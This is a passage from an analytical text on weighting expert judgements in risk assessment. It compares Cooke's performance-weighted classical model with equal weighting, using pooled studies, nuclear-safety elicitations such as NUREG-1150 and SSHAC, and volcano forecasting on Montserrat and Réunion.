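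Cooke and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but it may be larger than it looks, because a test on two seed questions barely penalises overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.56 on such a test. A pool whose 90 per cent ranges missed a quarter of the true values, instead of a tenth, would still average 0.44. A pool with ranges so wide that they never missed could average 0.65, more than the perfectly calibrated pool. The test therefore also favours wide ranges, which equal weights tend to produce.

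Scoring on only two seeds also changes the balance between accuracy and information, the two parts of the score. Accuracy dominates on ten or twenty seeds, as Cooke intended, but on two seeds average accuracy differs so little between reasonable pools that information largely decides which one wins. The 42 wins are good evidence that performance weighting gives much narrower ranges but is somewhat less accurate. A shopkeeper planning next year's prices would probably accept that trade, but it is less attractive to someone who mainly wants to know how likely an extreme outcome is.

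Performance weighting can narrow the pool because most experts judge their own uncertainty badly. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the supplement to the 49-study paper, only 140 of the 530 experts (26 per cent) pass the accuracy test at the 5 per cent level. Still, most panels have one or two members who pass, and the best and worst experts' scores on a panel usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

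How much performance weighting helps also depends mainly on the quality of the best expert. The typical out-of-sample ratio is 2.1 when that expert's accuracy score is above 0.5, but only 1.2 when it is below. The numbers of experts and seeds matter less. An analyst can check the best expert's score before deciding how to weight the panel. Colson and Cooke suggest running the 80/20 test on each new study, and say that an analyst might choose equal weights if performance weights do better in-sample but worse out of sample.

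### A different yardstick

All these comparisons use the same score that sets the weights, which favors performance weighting even on held-back seeds. Cooke and colleagues answer this objection by measuring the distance between a pool's median and the true value, which the classical model does not use to reward experts. They compare the results with the plain average of the experts' medians, which an analyst would probably use if the experts had given only a best guess.

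The benchmark's typical error was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median. Cooke and colleagues describe these ratios as improvements of 46 and 65 per cent, which correspond to reductions in error of about 32 and 39 per cent. The performance weights are item-specific, so they use each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of the average over all the seed questions.

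Most of the gain therefore comes from pooling whole distributions, which equal weighting also does. For one seed question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because a few were very high, but the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted pools were both close to 200.

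The equally weighted pool's typical error is about 13 per cent larger than the performance-weighted pool's (1.65 divided by 1.46), and this difference is the part of the gain that comes from the weights. Performance weighting gives 94 predictions out of 569 that are within 10 per cent of the true value, and equal weighting gives 81.

Performance weighting has a real but small advantage over equal weighting, and this result is in-sample because the weights come from the same seeds used to measure the advantage. Eggstaff and colleagues found some out-of-sample support: the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted median in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same seeds in millions of combinations, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

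### Skill or luck

Ten seed questions may be too few to separate skilled experts from lucky ones. Critics including Winkler and colleagues (2018) worry that an expert's score may not reflect lasting ability. An expert may be tired on the day, or the analyst may happen to choose questions that suit one person. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, asked whether weighting experts differently helps, and they stated in the title of their follow-up that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

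The weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 seeds for computing the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the weighting method rather than any particular set of weights, which is a problem for a decision-maker who receives only one set.

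Their main reply is a test of what they call the random expert hypothesis, which holds that experts' scores differ because of chance events during the elicitation, not because of lasting differences between the experts. If that were true, it should not matter who gave which answer. The test therefore shuffles the answers to each seed question among the panel's members and compares the scores of these scrambled experts with those of the real ones.

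For example, Anna, Ben and Carla's ranges missed 2, 11 and 2 of the twenty food prices. Shuffling the experts' answers for each food spreads the fifteen misses around, so each scrambled expert has about five and rarely as many as eleven. The average accuracy score also falls. It is 0.67 in the real panel, where Anna and Carla score 1 and Ben scores almost zero, but would be only about 0.3 if each expert had five misses. If Ben's poor record were just bad luck, real panels would look much like scrambled ones.

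Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the random expert hypothesis were true in every study, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95 per cent of the scrambled averages in two or three of them. It did so in 20, and the probability of that under the hypothesis is less than one in a trillion. They estimate that the hypothesis may still hold in about a fifth of the studies, where the experts are all about equally good or equally bad.

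The test gives strong evidence that differences in experts' performance persist from one question to the next. The evidence is stronger for the worst score on each panel than for the best, so seed questions may be more reliable for identifying a weak expert than for distinguishing the best expert from someone almost as good.

Cooke and colleagues argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis also rejects equal weighting, because equal weights could be at least as good as performance weights only if the hypothesis were true. This does not follow. Experts can differ in lasting ways while equal weights do just as well, either because averaging cancels more of the errors or because the seed questions measure the differences too crudely to be useful. In an earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi complain that defenders of equal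 weights seem to carry no burden of proof beyond raising doubts. The scrambling test shifts some of that burden onto those defenders, since nobody can now assume that experts are interchangeable, but it doesn't establish how far an analyst should act on the differences.

### When one expert gets all the weight

Optimisation often turns those differences into extreme weights. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the optimised pool gave one of them 98 per cent of the weight. A decision-maker who commissioned a panel of 15 might reasonably object to relying almost entirely on one expert.

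Cooke argues that giving experts zero weight does not mean rejecting them, because the smaller group's answers already contain their information. The analyst can check this by removing members of the group and seeing how much the result changes. Cooke can also point to the pooled record, in which performance weighting did better when one expert had all the weight (a typical ratio of 2.0) than when several shared it (1.4). However, those ratios come from the two- or three-seed tests that reward narrow distributions, and one expert's distribution is usually narrower than a mixture of several.

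Simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (October 2026) avoid this problem by using the quantile score, which measures how far the true values fall from a pool's quantiles. Each simulated panel had eight experts, who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Half the experts were badly calibrated in one kind of panel, and most were well calibrated in the other.

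On the new questions, performance weights without a cutoff gave an average penalty 16 to 19 per cent lower than equal weights did. The penalty with optimised weights ranged from 6 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. These simulations are also a counterexample to the argument from the random expert hypothesis. The hypothesis was false because the experts differed by design, but optimised weights sometimes did no better than equal ones.

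The comparison suggests that the seed questions contain useful information about who is reliable, and that optimising wastes much of it by discarding too many experts. Real panels may differ from simulated ones, in which the programmer decides each expert's flaws. Real data from the 49 studies offer a little support, though. For point predictions, either weights without a cutoff or optimised item-specific weights had the smallest errors, depending on how heavily large misses counted.

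Colson and Cooke found that optimising raised the pool's score in their 33 studies, but this was in-sample. Keeping every expert is one of the optimiser's options, so optimised weights can never score worse than weights without a cutoff on the seeds used to choose them. Neither 80/20 analysis tried weights without a cutoff on held-back seeds, which would be the most useful next test of the method.

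### Seeds that share a cause

The October 2026 paper is mainly about dependence between seeds, which can arise when analysts choose seeds that measure the same thing in several regions or years. In one set of simulations with fairly strong dependence, 10 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts failed the 5 per cent accuracy test with ten seeds, and 62 per cent failed with a hundred. Adding seeds of the same kind made the scores look more decisive without providing much more information.

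The 21 seeds in the political violence study were counts and shares of attacks and conflicts in eight regions over five periods. The paper roughly estimates that they carried as much information as about 11 independent seeds, though other reasonable assumptions give 8 to 15. If the seeds in all 45 published studies that the paper reanalyses counted as only half as many independent seeds, the share of experts failing the accuracy test would fall from 75 to 53 per cent. The expert with the most weight would change in only 9 per cent of the studies, because the correction affects the size of the scores much more than their order.

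Shared causes also weaken the evidence from cross-validation. If all the food prices come from a year when energy costs jumped, an expert who always guesses high will do well on both the seeds that set the weights and those held back for testing, but may do badly the following year. The paper recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split, which none of the pooled analyses did. The scrambling test has the same weakness. Shuffling breaks up the expert's run of good answers, so the test would correctly detect a lasting difference between experts, but one that came from a habit that happened to suit that year.

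In the simulations, performance weights based on accuracy scores corrected for dependence produced pools about as good as those from the ordinary weights, or slightly worse. This is because the ordinary scores penalized every expert too much, but penalized those who really were badly calibrated the most. The correction is more useful for deciding whether an expert has failed the test than for setting weights.

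### Pandemic forecasts

COVID-19 forecasts provide a comparison from outside Cooke's database, with a different weighting method and outcomes that were known within weeks. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined predictions from computer models and from people on two forecasting platforms. Between January and June 2021 they collected six forecasts of weekly cases in the United States and six of weekly deaths, each two or three weeks ahead. They chose the performance weights that would have given the pool the best average score on earlier rounds, the direct approach that Cooke rejects.

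The results depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. With one method, performance and equal weights did about equally well at forecasting cases. For deaths, performance weights improved the pooled forecasts from computer models, made little difference to those that combined models and people, and worsened those from people alone. With another method, performance weights improved the human and combined forecasts of deaths but worsened the computer models' forecasts. McAndrew and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear which weighting to use for a combined pool.

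Twelve targets are too few to count heavily against performance weighting, and the conditions were hard for it. By the last round, the method had at most ten earlier results from which to estimate weights for dozens of models and people, and about 70 per cent of the human forecasts were missing. It also had no safeguard against overfitting the weights to those few results. A small panel answering ten seed questions avoids the missing forecasts but provides just as few results for judging each expert.

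## Evidence from nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators turned to experts because the accidents that worry them most are too rare for past cases to show how likely they are. A reactor risk model combines many quantities, such as how often a valve sticks or how much pressure a containment building can withstand, and there is little data on many of them. The 1975 Rasmussen report on accident risk at American nuclear power plants was the first study to fill such gaps extensively with expert judgement.

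Criticism of how early studies used experts led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt a formal procedure for its next major study. That study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) set out the procedure's principles, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting everything. The procedure gave every expert equal weight.

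Some of the experts' disagreements came from how they interpreted the question. One NUREG-1150 panel gave probabilities for the pressure at which the containment building at the Peach Bottom plant would fail. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose report the NRC published in 1997, noted that each panel member had understood the question somewhat differently. The panel had debated whether the failure pressure was one fixed but unknown value or would vary at random. Seed questions might not expose this problem, because a well-calibrated expert can still misread a target question.

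Two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the late 1980s produced significantly different average results, and the experts within each study also differed significantly, according to a later NRC account. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of SSHAC's work by its members, concluded that such differences usually came from how analysts had run the studies, and less often from technical disagreements. The two responses to this in the 1990s were to test the experts and to improve how they talked to each other.

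### The joint European and American study

Between 1990 and 1999, the European Commission and the NRC jointly studied the uncertainty in their computer models of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) reports the results of eight expert panels. The experts estimated how a plume spreads through the air, how fast particles settle in dry weather and in rain, how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and farm animals, what dose people receive from material inside their bodies, and how many fall ill soon afterwards or develop cancer later.

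Many of these quantities are hard to measure because they involve long distances or long periods. Researchers can often measure similar quantities on a smaller scale, so the guide recommends basing seed questions on unpublished experiments of this kind. Seven panels each answered between 8 and 55 seed questions.

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
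|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Internal dose | 6 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
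| Late health effects | 8 | 0 | – | – | – | 0.28 |

Performance weighting gave more informative results than equal weighting on all seven panels with seeds, and more accurate results on six. At the 5 per cent level, a test would reject the equally weighted pool on three panels and the performance-weighted pool on one. However, these results are in-sample, and performance weighting slightly reduced accuracy in the pooled out-of-sample tests. The large gains here therefore probably come partly from choosing the weights on the same seeds.

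The experts' own scores are less open to this objection, because nobody fitted them to the seeds. Only 6 of the 47 experts who answered seed questions passed the accuracy test at the 5 per cent level, and on three panels no expert passed. Cooke and Goossens attribute poor scores to unfamiliarity with expressing uncertainty as probabilities, and stress that a low score does not mean an expert knows little about the subject.

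In the early health panel, all seven experts scored 0.0001 for accuracy, the lowest value in the tables, yet both pools passed the test. The experts' ranges were too narrow but lay in different places, so pooling them produced a much wider range. Because the accuracy scores were all the same, the weights depended on the information score. The experts with the narrowest distributions got the most weight, so the weights did little to identify good experts.

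The soil and plant panel performed poorly even when its experts' judgements were pooled. On one seed, the measured value was below the lower quantile of all four experts, so no linear pool could include it in its 90 per cent range, whatever the weights. Cooke and Goossens considered whether using 31 seeds had made the test too severe, but when they reduced the effective number to ten, the pools still scored only 0.04 and 0.01. They concluded that performance on the seeds did not justify confidence in the panel's results.

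Optimisation gave one expert all the weight on two panels, farm animals and dry deposition. Relying on one expert mattered little for farm animals, because another expert had scored almost as well and could replace the first. For dry deposition, removing the chosen expert cut the pool's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.05 and changed its distributions about as much as the experts differed from one another. Cooke and Goossens call the robustness of the dry deposition result marginal.

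The late health panel estimated deaths from cancer, which are among the most important results for the public. It also had no usable seed questions, because its questions were about survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and researchers were not due to publish the answers until 2001. The analysts therefore weighted the experts equally. For high doses, the panel's median was about 10 cancer deaths per 100 people for each gray of radiation (a unit of absorbed dose), with a 90 per cent range from 3.5 to 28.5. Four earlier estimates ranged only from 5 to 12. Cooke and Goossens point out that the spread of published best estimates does not measure uncertainty, and an analyst who used it that way would have been far more confident than this panel.

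### Representing the whole technical community

In SSHAC's view, a regulator needs to know what the whole informed technical community thinks, including how widely its members disagree. The panel is a sample of that community. An expert who scores badly on seed questions may still hold a view that many competent scientists share, and giving that expert no weight could remove the view from the result.

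For the most complex and controversial questions, SSHAC recommended a technical facilitator/integrator, usually a team of two or three people. The integrator makes sure all the experts have the same data and runs workshops where the experts question each other's models. The experts first give their own estimates and uncertainties, then estimate what the wider community would conclude if it had the same information and discussions. The integrator uses both sets of answers to construct a final distribution and takes responsibility for it.

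SSHAC asked experts to agree only on a distribution that represents the community's views, which seems to be much easier than agreeing on the right answer. In its workshops on how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake, the experts still preferred different models after long discussions. But when SSHAC asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were very similar.

If the experts cannot agree on a distribution, the next choice is equal weights. According to SSHAC's report, the integrator then does not have to identify the best expert, which is hard to defend in a regulatory dispute, or decide how much more weight that expert deserves. SSHAC considered equal weights fair only if the experts are equally credible, are either independent or equally dependent on one another, and together represent the community. The workshops are meant to create these conditions.

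Equal weighting can give an extreme view more weight than it has among specialists as a whole. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the weight. Budnitz and colleagues suggest that if only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, its weight should be one hundredth.

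This correction is large, but may not be large enough. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of an event at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 100. Equal weighting gives about 1 in 500. Cutting the fifth expert's weight from one fifth to one hundredth gives about 1 in 9,100, which is still eleven times the other four experts' estimate. When experts disagree by orders of magnitude, even an average that accurately represents the community's views can depend mostly on the highest estimate.

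SSHAC also allowed the integrator to do without fixed weights. For example, two experts might disagree about whether a piece of evidence is relevant. The integrator might decide that the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values of the quantity but could matter for moderate ones, and draw a curve that follows the expert who dismissed it more closely at very low values than at moderate ones. Equal weights, or a single set of performance weights, would combine the two experts' curves in the same proportions everywhere, whatever their reasons.

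A National Academies panel reviewed SSHAC's work and was impressed by the integrator's role and the ground-motion workshops. Given the state of formal methods at the time, it thought that combining experts' assessments by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. But it was not sure that experts could assess what the whole community thinks about every relevant issue.

A more basic weakness of the procedure is that nobody tests the integrator. The integrator may represent the community faithfully, but the community may be overconfident, as most of the experts in the joint study were. Workshops can correct errors from missing data or misread questions, but they can also make the remaining errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging. Cooke and Goossens argue that equal representation can produce a political consensus but not a rational one, which requires the parties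 to agree in advance on a method that includes an empirical check on the experts. But they accept that a decision-maker who cares more about political consensus could reasonably use equal weighting on the three panels where it did not do dramatically worse.

### Pipe breaks and the NRC's current guidance

The NRC continued to use expert panels without seed-based weights. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829; Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) estimated how often breaks of different sizes would occur in the cooling systems of the two main types of American reactor. In a proposed revision of its emergency cooling rules, the NRC used the results to choose the break size at which the requirements would change.

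Without seed questions, the analyst still has to choose a formula or rely on judgement. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, described alternative ways to combine the experts' probabilities and recommended sensitivity analysis. This is sensible for rare events, because arithmetic and geometric averages can differ by orders of magnitude. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) cites Stephen Hora's finding that geometric averaging works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, and does worse relative to equal-weight averaging as either condition fails. An analyst would need something like seed questions to know whether the experts are well calibrated.

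The 2024 guidance builds on SSHAC's procedure and says that an unbiased panel's judgements should ideally count equally. It adds that unequal weights are worth considering when a panel is unbalanced or some members cling to part of the evidence, but that weights without a sound rationale could introduce new biases. As an example of what such a rationale would need, it gives a clear method for calibrating experts' knowledge, which the classical model is meant to provide. The guidance's list of future work includes deciding whether weighting is acceptable at all.

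The NRC's trials also show how much the SSHAC approach depends on the way people run it. In a project on electrical cables damaged by fire, the panel spent most of its time estimating how likely a malfunction was and had little left to estimate how long it would last. The peer reviewers thought the stated uncertainty about duration was probably too small. In another project, on leaks between reactor systems, experts felt pressure from NRC staff attending as observers. Seed questions would not have prevented either problem, although they might have revealed some of the resulting overconfidence.

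### What seeds leave untested

All the panels in the joint study assumed that an accident had already released radioactive material from a reactor, and they estimated what would happen next. Their seed questions tested parts of that process. The results therefore support using performance weights to predict how far a plume will travel, but they provide no direct evidence about who is best at judging how likely a release is.

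Cooke and Goossens describe two studies that bear on whether skill on seed questions carries over to target questions. In one, teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge. The other followed Dutch weather forecasters for six years and found that they were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than over longer periods. Both results suggest that seed questions should come from the right field, and the second suggests that even these may overstate an expert's skill when the target is further from experience. The guide sets a fairly weak criterion for seed questions, which is that an expert should be able to make an educated guess at the answer.

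Experts who are good at estimating the parts of a risk may still be wrong about the whole, and seed questions about single components don't test for this. If a risk is the product of five factors and an expert estimates each at half its true value, the final figure is too low by a factor of 32. The estimate may also be too low because two safety systems can fail from the same cause, or because the model omits a way for the accident to happen.

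Training offers only limited help. The NRC recommends exercises in estimating very low probabilities, but reports that warning experts about their biases seems to have little effect. Regulators also can't wait for accidents to show which experts are more accurate. A decade without a meltdown, like a decade without an epidemic, would provide little evidence for choosing between two experts whose low estimates differ tenfold.

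## Evidence from volcanology

Volcanologists who advise on an erupting volcano often learn within months whether their forecasts were right. In 1995, scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began using the classical model to forecast a volcano's behaviour, and they scored their forecasts for long enough to build up a track record.

The idea of using formal elicitation in volcanic crises came from events on Guadeloupe in 1976, when the authorities evacuated a large population for several months because of an eruption that never fully developed. The scientists quarrelled in public with each other, with journalists and with politicians, and volcanology lost credibility. Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that he and Gordon Woo suggested in 1994 that volcanologists use the classical model to combine their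 opinions in a crisis. A year later, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after about 400 quiet years, and its monitoring team was the first to use a formal elicitation procedure in a volcanic emergency.

### Scoring the Montserrat team

In the first weeks, the team hurriedly wrote a small set of seed questions to test how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards rather than how much volcanology they knew. People had to estimate, for example, the percentage of deaths worldwide due to pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) and the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation. More than seventy scientists and technicians worked at the observatory over the next decade, and nearly all of them answered the same questions.

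Aspinall thinks the procedure took account of people whom a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. Local technicians often had more direct experience of the eruption than visiting scientists did, and the procedure weighted them by their answers instead of their rank. Because the scientists answered semi-confidentially, they could give their real opinions on life-and-death questions without having to defend them in front of politicians or the press.

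With the model's ordinary settings and no optimisation, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. An analyst can reduce this ratio by lowering the "power" of the accuracy test, which means calculating the score as if there had been fewer seeds. The ratio fell to 174 at half power and to 27 at one-third power.

In the earlier worked example, experts A and B had accuracy scores of 0.68 and about 0.002 on ten seeds. If the analyst counts those ten seeds as three and a third and leaves the observed shares unchanged, the scores become 0.92 and 0.17. This change alone raises B's share of the weight from 0.5 per cent to about 27 per cent.

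The analyst has to choose the power because the seed answers do not determine the right one. Aspinall favours flatter weights partly because people who commission a panel accept them more easily. He also argues that including more of the extreme opinions gives a more cautious picture of scientific uncertainty. Another reason for flatter weights is that related seeds provide less information than their number suggests, as in the political violence study. Still, adjusting the weights until users are comfortable makes the scheme a less objective test than the formula suggests.

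### From probabilities to evacuation zones

The eruption of the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat forced the evacuation of about 60 per cent of the island and reduced its population from 11,000 to about 4,000 (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009, *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*). In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. A Risk Assessment Panel made the first comprehensive risk assessment that December, and a Scientific Advisory Committee took over in 2003. According to *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015), the panels kept the same basic method from 1997 so that a change in the risk figure would reflect a change in the volcano.

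The committee usually met every six months. Its members discussed the monitoring data, computer models and the history of similar volcanoes, then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, typically for the next 12 months. In one question, they estimated the probability that the first significant development in the next year would be a return of flowing lava. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) reports a pooled answer of 34 per cent, with a range from 6 to 66 per cent.

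Because officials needed to know what such probabilities meant for the people living nearby, the analysts combined them with population data in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity. The simulation estimated the yearly risk of death for residents of each zone, such as 1 in 1,000. For the island as a whole, it estimated the probability that the volcano would kill at least ten people, at least a hundred, and so on. The panel could also run the simulation with a larger evacuation zone to estimate how much that would reduce the risk.

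A chart that compared individual risks with everyday hazards and dangerous jobs was popular with the authorities. Sparks (2019), in *Volcanoes and Society*, adds that the panel used the British Chief Medical Officer's risk scale and analogies familiar to the public. The scientists usually left uncertainty ranges off the diagrams of possible eruptions shown to the public, because Aspinall thought the extra detail would make the diagrams harder to understand. The committee published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks of each assessment.

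The Governor could order evacuations, while the volcano observatory gave day-to-day advice and recommended changes in the hazard level, so the panel's influence is hard to measure. Aspinall and Wadge found that most decisions about zone boundaries were consistent with the assessed risk, but that few, if any, could be traced to a specific piece of the panel's advice. The authorities did not formally tell the scientists why they moved a boundary, and Montserrat had no agreed level of tolerable risk.

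Even so, Aspinall and Wadge credited updated access restrictions with preventing injuries or deaths when several later flows travelled further towards populated areas. They reported that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, are more sceptical about separating scientific advice from policy. Scientists may see a line on a hazard map as a model's output, but residents can reply that the output depends on the inputs and that the line affects whether they can insure their homes. This objection concerns how people use the figures more than it concerns performance weighting. In their *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall*, Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo broadly agree that Cooke's method can increase objectivity and make scientists' assessments easier to trace.

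### How the forecasts turned out

Fifteen scientists took part in an elicitation in March 1997. Their mean estimate of the eruption's duration was 2.4 years, with an upper limit of about 50. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) made an early check of the team's record, but the observatory still called the method experimental and warned readers not to treat the mean as a prediction. Eruptions continued in episodes until 2010, so the mean was much too low, though the wide range included the outcome.

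Early assessments put the chance of a significant explosion at 10 per cent, and one occurred in September 1996. A single explosion can't show that this estimate was too low, but the observatory admitted that nobody had recognised the build-up at the time. That is more worrying, because it suggests that the team could miss the warning signs even of an event it had considered possible.

The team correctly forecast that the unstable Galways Wall, part of the crater rim, would probably crumble slowly over the three months after it began to deform. By March 1997 they had lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure, but that side of the volcano collapsed in December. Because a reasonable forecast can be badly out of date nine months later, Aspinall and Wadge treat each assessment as valid only until the next significant event.

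Later, the scientists tested 110 of the panel's scenario probabilities with the Brier skill score,

skill = 1 − B / B₀,

where B is the Brier score of the forecast and B₀ is the Brier score of an uninformed baseline. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline scores zero or less. Aspinall's scorecard has 84 positive scores out of 110, or 76 per cent. Among the 75 forecasts that he classes as life-critical, 61 were positive. That is 81 per cent, although both Aspinall and the later chapter with Wadge give it as 83.

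This is good evidence that the panel's forecasts were more informative than the baseline, but the number of positive scores is a poor measure of the panel's calibration. Suppose an event happens in one year out of ten and the baseline forecast is always 10 per cent. A forecaster who always says 1 per cent will beat the baseline, and so get a positive score, in the nine years when nothing happens, despite understating the risk tenfold. This mistake would show up in the average score but not in the number of positive scores.

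Aspinall interprets some of the failures on life-critical forecasts as caution, which suggests that the panel sometimes overestimated the danger. This is less serious than missing a deadly flow, though unnecessary evacuations also do harm. The 110 forecasts are also far from independent, because they all concern one volcano and a single quiet year can make many of them come true at once.

More importantly, the scorecard doesn't show whether performance weighting improved the forecasts, because it compares the panel with an uninformed baseline rather than with an equally weighted version of the same panel. All of the panel's skill could come from the scientists' knowledge, their discussions and the monitoring data. An analyst with the individual answers could calculate the equally weighted forecast for each occasion and score it against the performance-weighted one. This would test the two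 methods on real target questions, which is not possible with most of the pooled database.

### A rival score

Volcanologists have also compared the classical model with an alternative that gives more credit for accurate best guesses. Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2009), in *Metrics for expert judgement in volcanic hazard assessment*, replaced statistical accuracy with a score that rewards experts whose medians are consistently close to the true values. For each seed, they fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve on a bounded range, to each expert's three quantiles and used it to calculate a probability that measures how well the expert's central estimate matches the true value. The expert's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, and the expert's weight depends on both this score and an information score.

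The two methods can therefore rank experts differently. In Hanea and Nane's example, four exactly correct medians lowered an expert's accuracy score, but they would raise the expert's score under the alternative method.

*Comparison of a new expert elicitation model with the Classical Model* (2011), also by Flandoli and colleagues, used cross-validation to compare the alternative, by then called the Expected Relative Frequency model, with the classical model, equal weights and single experts. Aspinall, who helped develop the alternative, said in his 2013 talk that the classical model was best for estimating uncertainty and the alternative for estimating central values. This is plausible given what each method rewards, but the errors Cooke found in the 2011 code are a reason not to rely on the detailed results.

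For hazard maps, the classical model's strength is probably the more useful one. An official deciding where to stop an evacuation needs to know how far a flow could plausibly travel, not just the most likely distance. The best guess matters more for questions such as how much ash to expect in a typical eruption.

### Where the weights changed the answer

Other volcano panels have used between 10 and 16 seed questions. *Structured Expert Judgement in Volcanology* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2022) describes several of these panels.

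| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesuvius, 2008 | 25 | 10 | Types and timing of future eruptions |
| Campi Flegrei, 2013 | 8 | 16 | Where a new vent would open |
| Vesuvius, 2015 | 17 | 16 | Where a new vent would open |
| Cotopaxi and Guagua Pichincha, Ecuador, 2019 | 20 | 14 | Type and size of an eruption |
| Piton de la Fournaise, Réunion, 2021 | 28 | 16 | Course of a hypothetical eruption |

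These panels' results are often very uncertain even after weighting. For one type of eruption at Cotopaxi, the pooled probability was 44 per cent, with a range of 13 to 71 per cent. The 2015 Vesuvius panel gave the present cone a 44 per cent chance of being the site of the next vent. That estimate came from asking experts how much weight to give different maps of possible vents. No future observation will show what the right weights were, and even an eruption would test the resulting map at only one point.

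The Piton de la Fournaise exercise directly compared performance weights with equal weights. In *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, Tadini, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked experts from nine countries to respond online to an invented crisis at the volcano, which erupts about twice a year. By the time of the exercise, 81 eruptions had occurred inside its uninhabited caldera (a large volcanic basin) and two outside since its observatory opened in 1979. The invented eruption began outside the caldera, near a town of about 6,000 people. The experts received four bulletins and had twenty minutes to answer three questions about each.

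Full optimisation would have given weight to only two of the 28 experts. Tadini and colleagues thought this was too few for such an uncertain problem and used a cutoff of 0.01, which kept eight. They also dropped one seed question after seeing that the answers varied widely. They call this normal practice, but removing a question on which the panel did badly makes it look better calibrated than it was.

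On most of the twelve target questions, the two weighting schemes gave distributions with similar shapes and peaks, though the performance-weighted ones were usually more concentrated. Tadini and colleagues identify at least four questions on which the distributions differed. There were small shifts in how soon lava would reach the edge of the town and in the chance of a vent opening near the summit. The differences were larger for whether the crisis would end without an eruption within a week and whether an eruption would begin within six hours.

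For the six-hour question, the performance-weighted median was 41 per cent, with a range from 6 to 90. The distribution had two peaks. University and observatory scientists mostly put the chance near 90 per cent, while three civil protection officers and a retired journalist mostly put it near 20. This smaller group strongly influenced the weighted result because some of its members had scored well on the seed questions. The median describes neither group's opinion, so an official deciding whether to evacuate the town would learn more from seeing both peaks.

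Past eruptions give some support to the scientists' answer. Tadini and colleagues list how long the earthquake swarm lasted before each of 27 eruptions between 1998 and 2007, and 22 of the swarms lasted less than six hours. But the list leaves out swarms that ended without an eruption, and the recorded eruptions were inside the caldera, where magma may take a different route to the surface. The crisis was invented, so there is no outcome to show which group was right.

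The seed questions may have favoured experts with local knowledge. Fourteen of the sixteen were about the island's terrain and population or the volcano's past eruptions. Someone who had worked there for years might answer these well without being especially good at judging whether a swarm of earthquakes will lead to an eruption. The two largest disagreements were over probabilities of events, whereas most of the other targets were physical quantities, such as the width of a lava flow.

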